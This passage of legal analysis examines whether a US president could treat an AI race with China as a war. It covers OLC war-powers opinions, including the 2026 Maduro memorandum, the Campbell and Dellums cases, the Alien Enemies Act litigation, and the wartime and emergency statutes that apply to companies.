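A president who instead used the broad definition to interpret a law that does grant power would defeat Congress's purpose, because Congress chose a broad word in 1973 so that the Resolution would restrict more of what presidents do. Military judges saw a similar problem during the Vietnam War, when they refused to read "time of war" broadly enough to take a civilian out of the ordinary courts. Congress can also choose narrower words when it grants power, as it did in IEEPA, which lets a president confiscate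 foreign property only if there are "armed hostilities" or an attack. A confrontation without shots meets neither condition.

If American and Chinese fleets came close enough to fighting to meet the House committee's definition of hostilities, a president could plausibly say that war was "imminent" under a separate law, section 4882, and use that law to order companies to fill military orders first. The president's evidence would be the danger of a battle between the fleets, not China's progress in AI.

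## Kosovo and Venezuela: who decides what is a war

The War Powers Resolution limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without approval from Congress. Before an operation begins, government lawyers apply a different test, which is whether it would be "war in the constitutional sense". If it would not, they advise that the president can order it without that approval. This test is the closest the executive branch has come to defining war, so a president who called the AI race a war would have to explain how the race meets it.

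### The Justice Department's test

After President Donald Trump's missile strikes on Syria, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) set out the test in full in *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018). OLC asked first whether Trump could reasonably find that the strikes served important national interests, and then whether the "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" of the fighting might make it a war.

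OLC based the test on what presidents had done because it found court decisions on the subject "virtually non-existent". By its count, presidents had sent forces abroad without express authorization at least 125 times. It also cited *Bas v. Tingy* to distinguish declared wars from smaller conflicts. But in a footnote, OLC acknowledged that Congress had authorized the fighting in that case and accepted that some "imperfect" wars might also need its approval.

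Almost any president can meet the national interest requirement. OLC has accepted interests such as protecting Americans and their property, helping allies, supporting the United Nations and keeping a region stable. In 2018 it added deterring the use of chemical weapons, although it knew of no earlier president who had used this justification for military action. Its lawyers said they did not judge how important an interest was, which they considered mostly a question of policy. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* reports that the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith consider the concept very broad in modern practice, while their colleague Marty Lederman would limit it to significant interests that have supported such operations before.

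A president could easily describe a lead over China in AI as an important national interest, but under this test, an interest only helps to justify a military operation.

The other requirement, that the operation fall short of war, dates from Bill Clinton's 1994 plan to send up to 20,000 troops to Haiti to remove its military rulers. *Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Haiti* (1994), a letter from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) to four senators, gave three reasons why the plan was lawful: it matched the declared sense of Congress, satisfied the War Powers Resolution and was not a war. OLC thought the troops were unlikely to meet serious resistance or to suffer or inflict heavy casualties. A year later, it approved sending about 20,000 troops to enforce a peace agreement in Bosnia, but warned that ground troops were "an essentially different, and more problematic" kind of intervention,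 because they are hard to withdraw and the fighting may grow.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gave its most quoted definition of war in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), when Barack Obama bombed Libya. It said that only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" will generally count as war, typically ones that expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. In support, OLC argued that Congress had shown it was most concerned about long wars like those in Korea and Vietnam, because the War Powers Resolution allows hostilities to continue for 60 or 90 days. OLC gave Congress's wishes less weight than it had in the Haiti letter, saying only that the president's power existed at least where Congress had not specifically restricted it.

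The Syrian strikes were an easy case by this standard. The military fired 105 missiles at three sites, and all landed within a few minutes. No American aircraft entered Syrian airspace. OLC considered whether Syria, Russia or Iran might retaliate, and noted that planners had chosen the targets and timing to reduce that risk.

### The memorandum on capturing Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American special forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to the United States for prosecution. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had signed a memorandum approving the plan on December 23, a day after a briefing on the facts. The Justice Department released a heavily redacted version ten days after the raid, as Pompilio (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*.

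The Trump administration's lawyers expected the operation to remove Maduro to involve fighting. WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that they had been told to assume that "as many as 200 armed guards", sent and armed by another country, were protecting him in a fort. There might be 75 anti-aircraft sites along the approach. The US strike force included Delta Force soldiers and more than 150 military aircraft.

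Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* goes through the memorandum closely and finds that Gaiser conceded many of the points an opponent would have raised:

- The plan involved "boots on the ground", which he called the type of force most likely to require approval from Congress.
- The military would bomb targets before the troops landed. OLC had cited the absence of such a bombardment as a reason why the Haiti deployment was not a war.
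- A change of regime was an "inevitable" result. In 2018 OLC had counted it in Trump's favor that he was not trying to remove the Syrian government.
- Military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces.
- The raid would be an armed conflict under international law.

Gaiser answered the point about bombing by comparing the plan with the much longer air campaign in Libya. Just Security objects that he combined two precedents and ignored the limits of each. OLC had approved ground troops in Haiti partly because there would be no bombing, and bombing in Libya partly because no ground invasion would follow.

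| Operation | Forces | Ground troops | Bombing | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1994 | Up to 20,000 troops | Yes | None planned | Restore the legitimate government |
| Libya, 2011 | Aircraft, with more than 600 missiles and guided bombs | None, except for possible rescues | Yes | Protect civilians and support allies |
| Syria, 2018 | 105 missiles | None | Yes | Damage the chemical weapons program |
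| Venezuela, 2026 | More than 150 aircraft and special forces | Yes | Yes | Capture the head of state |

Gaiser's treatment of casualties is also hard to defend. He wrote that losing everyone in the strike force would probably not make the raid a constitutional war, because the casualties would not be sustained. For comparison, he cited 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam, but that is only the number killed in action, and about 58,000 Americans died in that war. Just Security replies that Congress passed the War Powers Resolution because of losses on that scale, so congressional approval can hardly become necessary only when losses reach it. OLC could say that since 1994 it has cited Vietnam and Korea as examples of real wars, but a clear example of a war does not establish that much smaller conflicts are not wars.

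The lawyers had the most trouble judging whether the raid would lead to a larger war. They asked what would happen if many Americans died or Venezuela fell into civil unrest, and officials assured them that there was no contingency plan for either. Gaiser therefore left both possibilities out of the operation he was assessing. In 2018, by contrast, OLC had given the military credit for planning how to avoid escalation. Just Security points out that Gaiser's approach gives officials a reason not to plan for a disaster, because the plan might show that they were risking a war. The raid ended within hours, so the lawyers were right that all-out war was unlikely, but that doesn't justify their reasoning.

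Gaiser wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid was not a war, but did not state that conclusion as his own. He added, in a passage quoted by the California television station KEYT, that Trump "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order it. Just Security considers this a departure from earlier opinions, in which OLC reached its own conclusion. The change is partly one of degree, since OLC also wrote in 2018 that Trump "had reasonably determined" that the Syrian strikes would not amount to a war. In that opinion, however, the lawyers also applied the test themselves and stated their conclusion. OLC is a much weaker check on a president who has already decided if it asks only whether a president could reach a certain answer.

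Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, makes a broader complaint in *This OLC Opinion Is ‘Bullshit’* (2026), using the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without concern for whether they are true. He notes that Gaiser's analysis of the president's constitutional authority relied on the Libya and Syria opinions and cited neither the Constitution's text nor any court decision. In effect, Maurer writes, OLC said that the raid was lawful because it had approved similar actions before. Some reliance on old opinions is unavoidable when courts have ruled so rarely. But Just Security adds that OLC usually writes down its approvals and not its refusals, so the precedents tend to expand the president's power.

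OLC also declined to decide whether the raid violated the United Nations Charter, reasoning that international law did not restrict the president as a matter of domestic law. Rosenblatt disagrees. He argues in Bloomberg Government that the Charter is a binding treaty that the president must faithfully execute, which would put the raid in Justice Robert Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest.

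Even some former insiders doubt that the test restrains presidents much. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, Goldsmith, who once led OLC, calls the office's opinions on force "promiscuously permissive" and says the only limit it acknowledges is the nature, scope and duration of an operation. Trump attacked Iran eight weeks after the raid on Caracas, and Anderson (2026) judged in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* that he had pushed even the executive branch's generous view of presidential authority to its limits.

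### Kosovo in court

Judges could in principle reject OLC's view of what counts as a war, but they usually dismiss lawsuits over war powers. They do so either because the plaintiff cannot show the concrete injury needed for standing or because the case raises a "political question". Such a question is one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or one that judges have no workable legal standard for deciding. The Congressional Research Service cites the example of *Smith v. Obama* (2016), in which a federal judge used both grounds to dismiss an Army captain's challenge to the campaign against the Islamic State.

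The bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 led to the clearest debate among judges about whether courts could define war. On March 24 NATO began air strikes to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. In late April the House of Representatives rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2, and a resolution authorizing the air strikes failed on a tie, 213 to 213. But the House also refused to order a withdrawal, and Congress funded the bombing, which lasted 79 days.

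Tom Campbell, a Republican representative from California, and 30 other members of the House sued Clinton, arguing that he had violated both the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because the members lacked standing. Judge Laurence Silberman wrote for the court that Congress could have forbidden the campaign by law, cut off its funding or impeached the president. The plaintiffs had tried to persuade their colleagues to stop the war but lost the votes, and the court would not reverse that defeat.

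This was enough to end the case, but Silberman wrote a separate opinion arguing that nobody else could have brought it either. He thought judges had no manageable standard for deciding when fighting becomes a war under the Constitution, or when it becomes "hostilities" under the 1973 law. He also read the *Prize Cases* to mean that when another country commits aggression, courts may not review how much force the president uses in response.

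Judge David Tatel agreed about standing but thought judges could decide what counts as a war. He wrote that courts regularly apply vague constitutional words, such as "unreasonable" in the ban on unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court had recognized scattered sea battles with France as a war, and later the fighting of 1861. Tatel thought judges could do the same for months of daily air strikes, in which 800 American aircraft flew more than 20,000 missions and caused thousands of enemy casualties.

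Tatel's precedents are a little weaker than he suggested. *Bas v. Tingy* depended on the meaning of "enemy" in a statute, and the majority in the *Prize Cases* deferred heavily to Abraham Lincoln. But in both cases the justices decided from the facts whether there was a war, so it is hard to accept that judges have no way to do so. Silberman's objection is stronger for a brief raid or a small deployment, where even OLC's list of factors may not give a clear answer.

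### Two earlier lawsuits

Other judges had thought before Tatel that a court could recognize a war. In *Mitchell v. Laird* (1973), the appeals court that later heard Campbell's case considered a suit over Vietnam by thirteen members of the House. The judges granted them standing and saw no great difficulty in determining whether there had been a war in Indochina, or whether it had become too long and too large for a president to continue without Congress. They also refused to treat votes to fund the war as approval of it, since a member may vote for the money without wanting the war to go on.

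The members still lost. The judges reasoned that Richard Nixon had inherited the war, so even if it was unlawful, his duty was to try in good faith to end it. They considered it a political question whether he was doing this properly. By 2000 members of Congress could rarely get a court to consider such a claim, because a 1997 Supreme Court decision had made it much harder for them to show standing.

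In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), 54 members of Congress sued to prevent a war. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush was sending enough troops to the Persian Gulf to attack. The Justice Department argued that only Congress and the president could decide whether such an offensive would be a war. Judge Harold Greene replied that this would leave Congress's power "at the mercy of a semantic decision by the Executive". He had no doubt that an attack by several hundred thousand troops would be a war. But he refused to issue an order because the case was premature. A majority of Congress had not yet taken a position, and Bush had not clearly committed to attacking. Congress authorized the war the following month.

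Greene worried about a president who avoids Congress by calling a war something else. A president who called an economic or scientific contest a war would also be making a semantic decision, but to gain power rather than escape a limit on it. Greene did not consider that case, but his reasoning suggests that a court should look at the facts in both.

None of these judges ruled that a president had started or continued a war illegally, and their restraint has strengthened the executive's position. OLC treats past operations as evidence of what the Constitution allows. In 2011 it cited the bombing of Yugoslavia as an example of a president using force without prior authorization, although the judges had dismissed Campbell's suit without approving what Clinton did.

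### Why a rivalry does not fit the test

OLC decides whether an operation is a war by considering ground troops, bombing, likely casualties, the military goal, the length of the fighting and the risk of escalation. These factors all concern armed force, but in a race to build AI, the United States and China would be training models, buying chips and recruiting engineers, so OLC would have no military operation to assess. The race might last many years, but duration counts in the test only because it measures how long troops are in danger.

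A president who called the race a war would also contradict the executive branch's own opinions. OLC has concluded that a president can send 20,000 troops to Haiti, fire hundreds of missiles at Libya and seize a foreign leader from a fort without starting a war in the constitutional sense. If those operations were too small to be wars, a technological race without fighting cannot be one under the same definition. Calling the race a war would not give the president any more power under this test, because OLC uses the word "war" for operations that may need approval from Congress.

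A defender of presidential power could reply that OLC's test is the wrong one here. OLC developed it to decide when a president may send forces abroad without Congress, not to define every kind of war or to determine what a president may do inside the United States during a dangerous rivalry. A president might therefore have some power over AI companies even though the race would never count as a war under that test.

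The reply is correct about the purpose of the test. In 2011 OLC concluded only that the president could direct "limited military operations abroad". The test alone therefore does not show that a president lacks domestic powers in a rivalry, or that he gains them once an operation is large enough. Harry Truman's war in Korea was prolonged, substantial and very costly, and he still could not keep the steel mills he had seized.

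But the same reply prevents a president from using the OLC opinions to justify a seizure at home. The opinions rest mainly on a long record of presidents sending troops abroad while Congress acquiesced. In the steel case, Justice Felix Frankfurter found no similar record for factory seizures. The president would still need a statute, or an inherent power that the Supreme Court did not recognize in 1952.

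The more realistic danger is that OLC would apply the Maduro memorandum's method to a domestic law. Its lawyers could write that a president "could reasonably conclude" that war with China was imminent, which would be enough to trigger section 4882. Officials would treat that advice as binding, but it would not bind a company that lost its data center. Unlike Campbell and his colleagues, the company could easily show the concrete injury needed to sue.

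A court may decline to rule even when the plaintiff has been injured. In 1998 Clinton destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, and the federal appeals court in Washington held in *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010) that the owners' claims raised a political question. The owners, however, asked judges to review the choice of a military target in a foreign country. An American data center company would ask whether Congress had allowed the government to take its property in the United States, as the steel companies did in 1952. The government might cite Silberman to argue that judges cannot tell when a war is imminent. The company could answer that Congress made this a condition of the power, and that the condition would mean little if only the president could decide whether it had been met.

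## The Alien Enemies Act cases: harm without an army

President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against members of a Venezuelan gang. He argued that migration and drug trafficking could amount to an invasion, though he did not claim that Venezuela had sent an army. In 2025 and 2026, federal judges had to decide whether they could question his claim that the condition for using this wartime power had been met. The litigation is the best recent test of whether a law written for war can cover other kinds of harm.

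### The 1798 law and the 2025 proclamation

The Alien Enemies Act lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country who are at least 14 years old and have not become American citizens. It applies during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government has "perpetrated, attempted, or threatened" an "invasion or predatory incursion" against American territory. The president must also publicly proclaim the event. Congress passed the law during the naval conflict with France, but President John Adams never used it.

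Before 2025, presidents had invoked the Act only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. In the first two cases, Congress had already declared war. In December 1941, shortly before Congress declared war on Japan, Germany and Italy, Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed that they were threatening an invasion or predatory incursion.

Trump's proclamation of March 14, 2025 concerned Tren de Aragua, which began as a prison gang. He found that Venezuela had given up so much territory to criminal groups that it had become a "hybrid criminal state". He said the gang, at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government, was engaged in mass illegal migration and "irregular warfare" and was using drug trafficking as a weapon. Trump ordered the removal of Venezuelan members who were neither American citizens nor permanent residents. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that opposed him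 in court, points out that earlier presidents had applied the Act to all citizens of an enemy country, never to a subset.

The law professor Steve Vladeck notes that the administration's intelligence agencies rejected the factual basis for the proclamation. When the government published it on March 15, officials were already preparing to fly hundreds of people out of the country. Judge James Boasberg in Washington ordered a halt that day, but the government refused to turn back planes that were in the air.

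### The Supreme Court on notice and judicial review

On April 7, in *Trump v. J.G.G.*, the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders 5–4. It held that detainees had to file habeas corpus petitions, normally in the district where the government was holding them, instead of bringing one nationwide case. It also required the government to give detainees enough notice to go to court before it removed them. The Court described judicial review under the Act as "limited", but allowed judges to decide "questions of interpretation and constitutionality" and whether a person was an alien enemy.

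Less than two weeks later, the government seemed about to remove a group of detainees from northern Texas without proper notice. Shortly before 1 a.m. on a Saturday, the Supreme Court ordered it not to. In May, the justices explained in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* that roughly 24 hours' notice, with no information about how to contest the removal, "surely does not pass muster". They asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to decide how much notice the detainees should get and whether the Act authorized their removal at all. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the gang's conduct was an invasion.

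### Who decides when a war has ended

The justices took their rule about interpretation from *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). Officials arrested Kurt Ludecke, a German citizen, on December 8, 1941. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and that July President Harry Truman proclaimed that dangerous enemy aliens were subject to removal. Ludecke argued that the president's power had ended with the fighting.

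The Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that neither Congress nor the president had ended the war, and that enemy aliens could still be dangerous "when the guns are silent". He wrote that judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" for questioning the president's view of that danger. Four years later Frankfurter voted against Truman in the steel case, where Congress had given the president no comparable power.

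The law was inconsistent about when the war with Germany ended. The war was still going on in June 1948 for the purpose of removing enemy aliens, but *Lee v. Madigan* treated June 1949 as peacetime for military trials.

Two later decisions limited the discretion *Ludecke* had left to the president. In 1950, in *Johnson v. Eisentrager*, the Supreme Court wrote that judges could "ascertain the existence of a state of war". In 1952, without asking whether Truman agreed that the danger had passed, it held that the government could no longer use the Act to remove another German, because Congress had ended the state of war the previous October.

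### The panel's ruling of September 2025

On September 2, 2025, a Fifth Circuit panel voted two to one to block removals under the Act in the Texas case, now called *W.M.M. v. Trump*. Judge Leslie Southwick wrote the main opinion, and Judge Irma Ramirez agreed with him on blocking the removals.

Southwick distinguished the facts in the proclamation from Trump's labels for them. He accepted every factual finding, including the disputed one that Maduro's government was directing the gang. But he thought judges had to decide whether those facts fit the words of the Act, since there would be little point in interpreting a law without applying it. A president therefore has to describe what is happening and cannot simply announce that there has been an invasion.

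The government argued that "declared war" already covered attacks by foreign armies, so the other two terms, "invasion" and "predatory incursion," must require something less. It defined a predatory incursion as a coordinated entry with a common, destructive purpose. Southwick replied that Congress could have been listing different levels of armed conflict. He defined an invasion as an act of war in which a military force sent or directed by another country enters the United States with hostile intent. He considered a predatory incursion smaller, but still requiring "armed forces of some size and cohesion" under a foreign government's direction.

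Southwick based these definitions on dictionaries and how people used the words at the time. Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary applied "incursion" to small parties from an enemy army that enter a territory to attack or plunder it. In June 1798, Secretary of State Timothy Pickering wrote that the militia might be able to repel small "predatory incursions" by the French, but not an invasion by an army of veterans. James Madison, who opposed the Federalist laws on aliens, called invasion "an operation of war".

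Southwick also considered the Alien Friends Act, a companion law that Congress had passed less than two weeks earlier. It let the president expel any foreigner he considered dangerous, whether or not the person's country was hostile. Southwick thought it would have covered the gang, but it expired in 1800. Trump was in effect using the wartime law to replace a peacetime power that Congress had allowed to lapse.

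Southwick did not limit the Act to the weapons of 1798. He acknowledged that countries can now harm each other in new ways, "such as using computers to disrupt or even cripple an enemy". But a modern method must still be comparable to what people in 1798 would have understood as an invasion or predatory incursion. He applied this test to each of Trump's findings:

- A foreign government could have encouraged its people to migrate illegally in 1798, and the Act would not have covered it. Trump had not found that the migrants were an armed, organized force.
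- An enemy could also have tried to sicken Americans in 1798, but this would not have been an invasion. Southwick reached the same conclusion about drug trafficking, though he accepted that the gang was using drugs as a weapon.
- "Irregular warfare" was a label, because the proclamation did not describe any acts of warfare.

The majority would have ruled for Trump on the requirement that a foreign government be responsible. France had used privateers, and Britain had hired German soldiers to fight in the American Revolution, so an enemy need not use its own regular forces. The government lost this part of the case only because it had not identified an organized armed force behind the harm. A president who relied on a purely economic or technological rivalry would have the same problem, even if judges accepted all his claims about the other country's intentions.

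The case might have been harder if the proclamation had included an FBI assessment that the government gave the court. The assessment predicted with medium confidence that some Venezuelan officials would use gang members to threaten, abduct and kill Maduro's critics in the United States. Armed gangs killing for a foreign government would be much closer to a predatory incursion than migration is. Southwick did not treat the assessment as one of the president's findings, because it was not in the proclamation. Presidents therefore have a reason to include more violence in their findings, since judges would accept those findings as true.

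*Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) explains that the judges divided differently on notice. Southwick and Judge Andrew Oldham thought the seven days the government now offered were enough on the limited evidence available. Ramirez would have required at least 21 days, because even detainees with lawyers had struggled to speak to their lawyers within a week.

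### Oldham's case for the president

Oldham argued in dissent that the president alone decides whether there is an invasion or a threat of one. His strongest precedent was *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott refused to serve when the president called out the militia during the War of 1812. Justice Joseph Story held that the authority to decide whether there was "imminent danger of invasion" under the act of 1795 "belongs exclusively to the President". He added that the president's evidence might fall short of strict proof, and that revealing it might expose state secrets.

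Oldham read *Ludecke* in the same way. Some judges have suggested that the case applies only to whether a danger continues, not to whether it existed in the first place. Oldham asked why judges would be competent to assess a threat when it begins but lose that competence later. He also noted that officials, relying on Roosevelt's finding of a threatened invasion, had arrested Ludecke three days before Congress declared war on Germany.

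This is a good point about how Roosevelt used the Act, but a weaker account of what the Supreme Court decided. Congress had declared war, so by 1948 nobody needed Roosevelt's finding, and the dispute was about whether that war had ended. Southwick thought the Court might defer less to presidents on the facts without a declaration of war, but he left that question to the justices.

Southwick also answered *Mott* by pointing out that the act of 1795 repeatedly used phrases such as "as he may judge", which the Alien Enemies Act does not contain. He thought that letting a president summon troops quickly against an invader was different from letting him detain and remove people living in the country.

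Both judges cited *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), which is especially relevant to a president who wants to control an industry. Oil producers in East Texas were pumping more than state regulators allowed. The governor declared that several counties were in insurrection, and troops closed the wells. Oldham called the governor's description "patently absurd", but stressed that the Supreme Court had still treated his decision that he needed military help as conclusive. Southwick emphasized that the Court then upheld an order against the governor because no military necessity justified using troops to limit oil production. A company might therefore keep control of its property even if judges refused to question the emergency.

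Oldham argued only that a president's application of the word "invasion" to complicated facts is final. He accepted that the word has limits and gave the example of double parking at a grocery store, which no proclamation could turn into an invasion.

The government's lawyer, Drew Ensign, took a more extreme position when the full Fifth Circuit heard the case in January 2026. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod asked whether a president could use the Act against a "British invasion" that was corrupting young minds, according to The Independent's *Would President Donald Trump deport The Beatles?*. Ensign replied that the president had that power and that only Congress could stop him, according to Briefly's *Could a president deploy wartime law against the Beatles?*. On that view, a president could presumably also call a foreign company's success in the American market an invasion.

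### A dismissal without an answer

By then the panel's ruling no longer had legal force, because the full Fifth Circuit had vacated it on September 30, 2025, and agreed to rehear the case (*W.M.M. v. Trump*, 2025). Southwick objected that only the Supreme Court could settle the matter, and that at least four other appeals courts had paused similar cases to wait for a result.

On August 13, 2026, the court dismissed the appeal in *W.M.M. v. Trump* as moot because the government had removed all three men who had sued, under ordinary immigration law rather than the Alien Enemies Act (Elrod, 2026). Their lawyers asked to substitute five other detainees. The court refused because no judge had certified the case as a class action, but it left the trial court free to consider new plaintiffs.

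Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have upheld the proclamation. He argued that judges never question whether Congress was right to declare war, so they should not question a president's proclamation of an invasion. He thought deference was especially appropriate because the Act covers invasions that are only "attempted or threatened".

A declaration of war triggers the Act by itself, but a proclamation of an invasion or incursion does so only if the invasion or incursion exists. A president who proclaims an invasion is also deciding whether to give himself more power, while Congress gains no power to remove anyone by declaring war. Nine months later, the Justice Department's memorandum on capturing Maduro conceded that commanders had not called his actions a direct or imminent threat to American forces.

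No appeals court has made a binding ruling on the proclamation, so this administration or a later one could use the same theory again. Vladeck still considers the litigation a defeat for Trump, because there is no public sign that the government has removed anyone under the Act since March 15, 2025. He infers that its lawyers expected to lose in the Supreme Court and so avoided taking the case there. His inference is plausible, because the delay kept the removals on hold and a government confident of winning would have wanted a quick decision.

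### Other laws that apply before a war

The Alien Enemies Act applies only to foreign citizens, but two other laws with similar triggers could affect American companies. One is section 606 of Title 47, "War powers of President", from the Communications Act of 1934. The other is section 4882 of Title 10, which covers military orders and the seizure of manufacturing plants.

| Law | Trigger | What a president may do |
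|---|---|---|
| Alien Enemies Act | A declared war, or an actual, attempted or threatened invasion or predatory incursion, which the president proclaims | Detain and remove citizens of the hostile country |
| Section 606(a) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Give chosen messages priority on communications networks |
| Section 606(c) | A proclamation of war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Close or take over radio stations |
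| Section 606(d) | A proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | Close or take over facilities for wire communication |
| Section 4882 | War, or a time "when war is imminent" | Order products, and take plants whose owners refuse |

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the powers in section 606 as available in wartime or a national emergency. This is too broad, because an emergency is enough for radio but not for wires. The difference mattered before the United States entered the Second World War. In *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941), Charles Fahy, a senior Justice Department lawyer, advised that Roosevelt could control radio stations under the 1934 act but had no similar statute for cables. Fahy believed the president could still censor cable messages as commander in chief, because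 Roosevelt had proclaimed an unlimited national emergency, but he recommended a new law "to put the matter beyond doubt".

Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to a congressional report in the Congressional Serial Set, presidents had held a similar power during the First World War, but it had lapsed. Congress required war or a threat of war for the new power rather than copying the broad trigger it already used for radio. A president who declared only a national emergency and then took over a wire network would therefore struggle to rely on Fahy's theory today. Under Justice Robert Jackson's scheme in the steel case, a court could find that Congress had implicitly refused the power.

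The wire power is broad once a president can use it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, any government department can take control of a facility if the owner receives just compensation. A person who disobeys can go to prison for a year, or for up to 20 years if the aim was to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The power lasts until six months after the threat of war ends. Congress can end it sooner by concurrent resolution, although that may not bind the president after *INS v. Chadha*.

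Congress wrote section 606 for telephones, telegraphs and radio, and how it applies to modern networks is unsettled. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that the section could let the president do much more than turn off the internet, because the president could also decide which messages carriers must send first. But the president can use that priority power only during an actual war.

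The plant law has fewer safeguards. Congress passed it in its present form in 1993 as section 2538, and a 2021 law renumbered it 4882. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, only the secretary of defense could carry out the president's orders at first, but since 1994 the head of any department has been able to do so. The government can take a plant if its owner refuses to supply goods at a price the department head considers reasonable. The law sets no date for returning the plant and does not require the president to make a proclamation or report to Congress.

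### What "threat" and "imminent" require

Southwick thought "attempted" and "threatened" simply extended the Alien Enemies Act to failed invasions and incursions. That works for "attempted", but a country can threaten an invasion without attempting one. Oldham's account of the 1798 debates is more convincing. Representative Matthew Lyon moved to delete "threatened" because he considered it too vague a basis for such a great power. When he tried again, fewer than a fifth of the members present supported him. Harrison Gray Otis, who defended the bill, admitted that its language was "indefinite". Congress knew that it was letting presidents act before an attack.

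However, members feared a military attack. Southerners expected the French to land on their coast, and one representative told the House that a French commander in the Caribbean had 5,000 of his best troops ready. "Threatened" therefore lets a president act earlier, but the threat must still be of a military attack. By the same reasoning, a rival's technological lead would count as a "threat of war" under section 606 only if it made armed conflict likely.

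The judges' disagreement matters most when a president says that conflict is likely. Oldham would treat the president's judgment as final. Southwick would require the president to describe the evidence, such as troop movements or an ultimatum, and judges would accept those facts but decide for themselves whether they amounted to a threat of war. It is less clear how Southwick would treat a prediction, such as a statement that China will attack within a year. He could accept it as a factual finding or examine it as a conclusion. Since he read *Ludecke* as making the president's "belief" about enemy aliens conclusive, a president with detailed intelligence might succeed even under his approach.

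"Imminent" is stricter than "threat" because the war must also be close. But a government lawyer defending a seizure under section 4882 could rely on *Mott*, where the Supreme Court let the president decide whether an invasion was imminent. The best answer is that in section 4882 Congress left it to a department head's "opinion" whether a factory can readily be converted to military production, and let the same official judge a reasonable price. Congress used no similar language about whether war is imminent, so a court could infer that war must actually be imminent, whatever the president believes.

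The wording of Section 606(d) favors the president more, because the power becomes available "upon proclamation by the President" that a threat of war exists. Even Southwick might find it difficult to question whether the proclaimed threat exists, though he could still insist that "war" means armed conflict. Presidents therefore have a better chance of avoiding judicial review when they take over a wire network than a factory.

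A company that received an order under section 4882 would have to decide whether to comply before any court had settled these questions. If it refused and judges later followed *Mott*, its executives could go to prison.

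## The tariff emergencies: what a declared emergency unlocks

A president can declare a national emergency without claiming that war exists or is coming, a claim that the plant and wire laws both require. Presidents have declared emergencies over cyberattacks, foreign technology and, in 2025, illegal drugs and the trade deficit. President Donald Trump used the drug and trade emergencies to tax imports from nearly every country, and in 2026 the Supreme Court had to decide whether the emergencies allowed those taxes.

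### How an emergency begins and ends

Congress' *National Emergencies Act* (1976) contains no definition of an emergency, so in practice the president chooses what to call one. The Act regulates the procedure instead:

1. The president declares an emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. The president names the laws that officials will use, either in the declaration or in a later order. Until then, nobody may use any emergency power.
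3. Twice a year, the president reports to Congress on what the emergency powers have cost.
4. Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency.
5. The emergency expires on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress.

Presidents must now name the laws they invoke, which is the clearest change from 1950, when Harry Truman declared an emergency without citing a statute. The yearly deadline has made less difference, because a president can meet it by issuing a brief notice.

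Congress can end an emergency early only by passing a law. The 1976 statute allowed Congress to use a concurrent resolution, but after *INS v. Chadha*, Congress changed the requirement to a joint resolution in 1985, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, opponents usually need enough votes to override a veto.

Members of Congress have rarely succeeded in ending an emergency. By February 2025 they had submitted 16 resolutions to do so, and only one had become law (Greene, *National Emergencies Act*, 2025). President Joe Biden signed that resolution in 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency. Both houses later voted to overturn Trump's tariffs on Canada, but neither majority was large enough to override a veto (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

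House leaders also found a way to avoid such votes. Under the Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full house must vote within three more. But the Act recognizes that each house may change its own rules. During the tariff dispute, the House adopted a rule under which the days did not count as calendar days, so the deadline could not arrive. The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* criticizes leaders for putting such changes into the rules for debating other, essential bills, which denied members a separate vote on the changes. The group opposes the tariffs, but its criticism would apply to any emergency.

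As a result, emergencies last a long time. President Jimmy Carter declared the first one under the Act in November 1979, over the hostages in Iran, and Trump renewed it in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Only four emergencies were in force when the Senate investigated them in the 1970s. By January 2024, 39 were in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) alone (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). The newer ones are narrower, because each gives the president only the powers in the laws he has named.

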